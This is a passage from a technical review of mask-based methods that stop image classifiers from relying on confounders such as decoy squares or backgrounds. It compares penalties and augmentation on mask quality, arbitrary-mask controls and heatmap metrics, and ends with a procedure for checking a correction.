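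This gap may be partly avoidable. Someone with 60 masks could make hundreds of copies from each, or give the copies more weight in the loss, much as λ sets the weight of a penalty. Friedrich and colleagues apparently made only one copy per mask. The penalty needs a similar adjustment because the explanation loss shrinks when there are fewer masks. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the explanation loss and the prediction loss are about equal.

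A few dozen masks may be enough for the digits only because the square has just four possible positions. Backgrounds vary much more. On ImageNet-9, the gain that Chang and colleagues got from edited images kept growing as more training images had annotations, up to the full set of roughly 45,000.

In 2025, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reported that RRR and worst-case training with interval bounds (IBP-Ex) quickly lost worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST as the share of images with masks fell. But the experiment also cut weight decay in proportion to that share, and this probably caused the loss. Accuracy hardly changed when weight decay stayed at its tuned value. Cert-R4, which used no weight decay, kept its accuracy until no masks were left, which is better evidence that partial annotation can be enough. The paper concludes that masks on 20% of the training images suffice,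 which for MNIST would still be 12,000 masks.

Ross and colleagues also found a way to avoid drawing masks by hand. They trained an ordinary network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and used those pixels as masks for a second network. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered the accuracy lost to the square. Repeating the procedure gives a series of networks that use different evidence, and by the last round some explanations highlighted the square again. Someone still has to choose among the networks, by inspecting their explanations or by testing them on unconfounded images.

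### Incomplete and misplaced masks

Friedrich and colleagues also tried deliberately poor masks. Half masks covered 8 of the square's 16 pixels. Arbitrary masks marked a 5 by 3 rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the square and the digit, and empty masks marked nothing. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on decoy digits from the uncorrected network's 78.9%.

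| Method | Correct masks | Half masks | Arbitrary masks | Empty masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR (input gradients) | +19.9 ± 1.2 | +19.6 ± 1.4 | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +1.0 ± 2.8 |
| RRR-G (activation maps) | +18.5 ± 1.8 | +9.5 ± 7.0 | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +1.8 ± 3.0 |
| RBR (influence functions) | +20.2 ± 1.2 | +17.2 ± 1.8 | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +1.5 ± 1.9 |
| CDEP (relevance scores) | +18.2 ± 1.8 | +17.9 ± 1.4 | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +3.5 ± 4.5 |
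| HINT (reward for the right region) | +17.7 ± 1.5 | +17.7 ± 1.6 | +4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.4 ± 6.3 |
| Randomised copies (CE) | +20.0 ± 1.3 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +0.3 ± 3.0 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |

With half masks, RRR-G lost about half of its gain and the copies lost two-thirds, although Friedrich and colleagues describe half masks as nearly as good as correct ones. On the clothing images, the copies gained only 3.4 points with half masks, compared with 29.4 with correct ones, and RRR's gain fell from 31.1 to 24.2 points.

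The copies work badly because they keep half of the square. In a copy of a 7, eight of the square's pixels are random and the other eight still have shade 80. Every 7 in the training set, original or copy, therefore contains a strip of that shade, and the strip alone predicts the label perfectly. Making more copies with the same masks would not change this.

RRR leaves half of the square unpenalised too, so the network could rely on those eight pixels. It probably doesn't, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere. A 5 by 5 pixel filter that responds to the shade of the unmasked half will usually respond to the masked half as well, and the penalty discourages responses to the masked half. A network without shared filters might more easily use the unmasked half, but the trial did not include one.

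*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* tested four kinds of error in the masks for its R4 penalties: placing the mask far from the confounder, shifting it slightly, shrinking it and enlarging it. Enlarging the mask lowered accuracy the most, because the penalty then also suppressed useful pixels. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, especially on DermMNIST, where the masks are larger. Shrinking the mask had little effect. The paper advises practitioners to prioritize mask quality over quantity.

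For a penalty, it seems safer to draw a mask slightly too small than too large. The half-mask result suggests the opposite for randomised copies, because any part of the confounder outside the mask remains in every copy. Neither trial tested enlarged masks with copies, and a mask that is much too large would erase part of the object.

Software can draw the masks instead. Chang and colleagues suggest using pretrained segmentation models, and *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a mask generator together with the classifier. That paper finds that good masks improve generalisation and poor ones make predictions worse. A generator that learns from confounded images might mark the confounder as relevant because it predicts the label. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) recommends checking generated masks independently because they can contain systematic errors. It adds that human masks can leave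 out legitimate context, and lists sensitivity to noisy masks as future work.

### Repeating the training with arbitrary masks

If a method gains as much from meaningless masks as from correct ones, its gain doesn't come from the information in the masks. CDEP failed this check on the digits, with gains of 17.8 and 18.2 points. On the clothing images, it gained 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones, so about two-thirds of the benefit didn't depend on marking the right region.

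Friedrich and colleagues add that CDEP improved the network by 3.5 points even with empty masks, but that gain is smaller than its standard deviation. CDEP seems to need a region to penalise, though not necessarily the right one. This may be because the arbitrary rectangle, like the square, usually covers a plain area near the edge of the image, so a penalty on one may weaken filters that also respond to the other. Repeating the check with rectangles on the digit would test this.

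RBR's accuracy fell by 22.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6. The method probably failed in some runs and worked in others, since two runs out of five at chance level and three at about 88% would give roughly these figures. On the clothing images, accuracy fell by 37.3 points. A practitioner whose masks might be wrong should therefore be wary of RBR.

The other four methods pass the check on the digits. This is almost guaranteed for randomised copies, because randomising an irrelevant rectangle leaves the square intact.

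The check had already exposed a problem in another field, visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture and can often guess the answer from the question alone. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, used a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test, so guessing fails. Their uncorrected model scored 40.1%. HINT raised this to 48.2% with human importance maps, 48.0% with the same maps inverted and 48.1% with random maps. The differences between the three HINT versions were not statistically significant.

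HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to between 71% and 74%, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that HINT worked by making the model worse at memorising common answers. To test this, they dropped the maps and added a loss that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. This loss gave a test accuracy of 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data. HINT passes the arbitrary-mask check on decoy digits but fails it on this dataset, so a method that passes on one benchmark still needs checking on a new dataset.

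Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a method that directs a model to the right evidence should not lower it drastically. Some drop is normal when a confounder had helped the network classify difficult training images. The best reference point, when available, is the training accuracy of a network trained without the confounder.

Each term in a multi-term loss needs a separate check, because testing only the combined loss can hide differences between terms. *VisFIS* (2022) combines four terms for visual question answering, and the combination does not improve accuracy with random masks. When the experimenters gave random masks to one term at a time, three terms lowered accuracy, but the term for invariance to unimportant features did not.

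A method that fails the check may still make the network more accurate. But in that case the annotation work was unnecessary, and a general regulariser such as weight decay might work equally well.

### Better accuracy without better heatmaps

People often judge a correction by whether the network's heatmaps have moved to the right place. Viviano and colleagues tested this idea on chest X-rays with two artificial confounders. In one task, the network detected enlarged hearts, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two hospital collections. The mask hid the edges of every image. In the other, the network detected pneumonia, and 90% of the positive images showed the chest from the same direction, front or back. Boxes marked the diseased areas. The test sets reversed both correlations.

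The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, and the overlap between the heatmap and the relevant region. To calculate overlap, the highest-scoring pixels are selected, as many as the region contains, and the area they share with the region is divided by the total area the two cover. The heatmaps here use integrated gradients, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
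|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant pixels shuffled | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Activations matched to a shuffled copy (ActDiff) | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gradient penalty on the gap between logits (GradMask) | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.05 |

On the view task, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. GradMask raised the overlap but did no better than guessing. On the hospital task, shuffling gave the highest AUC with far less overlap than ActDiff or GradMask. Viviano and colleagues found that overlap and AUC rose together on their synthetic images of crosses, where the confounder was a small box, but not on the X-rays.

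A difference between the confounders could explain this. The average front and back views differ in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, so no mask around the diseased area can separate the view from the disease. A network that ignores everything outside the mask can still recognise the view. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets with large shifts between training and test, and that the relationship might be stronger in other settings.

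Shuffling irrelevant pixels is a simple form of augmentation, so the results also allow a rough comparison of the two uses of a mask. Shuffling beat GradMask on both tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. Using a mask lowered the AUC when the view was unrelated to pneumonia and there was no confounder to remove. Ordinary training then reached 0.76, compared with 0.75 for GradMask, 0.60 for ActDiff and 0.50 for shuffling.

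### Why penalties look good on their own heatmaps

Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score (WR) to replace inspection by eye. They set negative explanation scores to zero, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and call a pixel active if its score exceeds a threshold, which they take from the average over all heatmaps for the test set. With b_d equal to 1 at active pixels and m_d equal to 1 at masked ones,

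WR = Σ_d m_d · b_d / Σ_d m_d

WR is thus the share of the confounder's pixels that the heatmap highlights. The table gives it in percent for three explanation methods.

| Method | Digits: input gradients | Digits: Grad-CAM | Digits: LIME | ISIC: input gradients | ISIC: Grad-CAM | ISIC: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
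| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Randomised copies | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

On the digits, RRR and RRR-G each score best on the kind of heatmap they penalise. LIME, which neither penalty uses, still highlights about a third of the square for both networks. The pattern is less clear on the skin lesions, where RRR-G also scores lower than RRR on input gradients, although RRR's score varied a lot between runs.

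A comparison of penalties with augmentation favours the penalty if it scores both with the explanation that the penalty minimises. Judged by input gradients, RRR completely removes the model's reliance on the square, while training on randomised copies does not. The two methods score within five points of each other under Grad-CAM or LIME, and their test accuracies are almost identical.

WR also does not track accuracy. HINT raised accuracy on the digits by nearly 18 points, although its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted more of the square than before. On the skin lesions, RRR-G cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on images without patches stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower score as evidence that the correction worked, but the uncorrected network may have made little use of the patches. RRR halved the input-gradient score, but the accuracy gap between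 images with and without patches widened from 4.6 to 6.1 points.

In 2021, Chang and colleagues found a similar mismatch on Waterbirds. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each pixel's heatmap score predicts whether the pixel belongs to the bird. A higher value means more focus on the bird. Their heatmaps came from DeepLiftShap, which compares the network's response to an image with its response to reference images.

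| Training | Focus on the bird, swapped backgrounds | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 76.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 55.0 | 77.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty, λ = 1,000 | 57.7 | 72.4 |
| Bird removed, GAN inpainting | 48.4 | 85.6 |
| Random background | 50.6 | 80.7 |
| Inpainting, random background and penalty | 50.2 | 90.6 |

The strongest penalty gave the best focus but the lowest accuracy in the table, below that of the uncorrected network. Inpainting raised accuracy without improving focus. Across all the models that Chang and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, focus accounted for 8% of the variation in accuracy on swapped backgrounds (R² = 0.08). The figure was 16% for wildlife cameras at new locations and 40% for ImageNet-9 objects on the background of the next class, so heatmaps are sometimes more informative than they were on Waterbirds.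 The penalty did not act on DeepLiftShap heatmaps, so measuring focus with a different explanation method from the one penalized does not make it a reliable measure of accuracy.

Inspecting heatmaps by eye is even less reliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) trained networks on digit images with randomly assigned labels, so the labels carried no real information about the digits. Some of the heatmaps, including those from integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

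### A procedure for checking a correction

1. Test the network on images in which the confounder has changed. Include at least one kind of change that did not appear in training, such as removing the confounder after training on randomised versions of it. If one combination never occurs in the data, paste the confounder onto images that lack it.
2. Score each group separately. For a two-class task, also adjust the threshold of the uncorrected network until it makes one kind of error as often as the corrected network, and then compare the other kind.
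3. Train again with arbitrary masks of the same size, keeping λ, weight decay and the number of runs the same. For augmentation, edit the arbitrary region instead of the confounder. If most of the gain remains, the correct masks were not responsible for it.
4. Examine heatmaps from a method that played no part in training, next to those of the uncorrected network. For an input-gradient penalty, one option is occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. If the heatmaps highlight an unexpected region, change that region in the test images and measure accuracy again.
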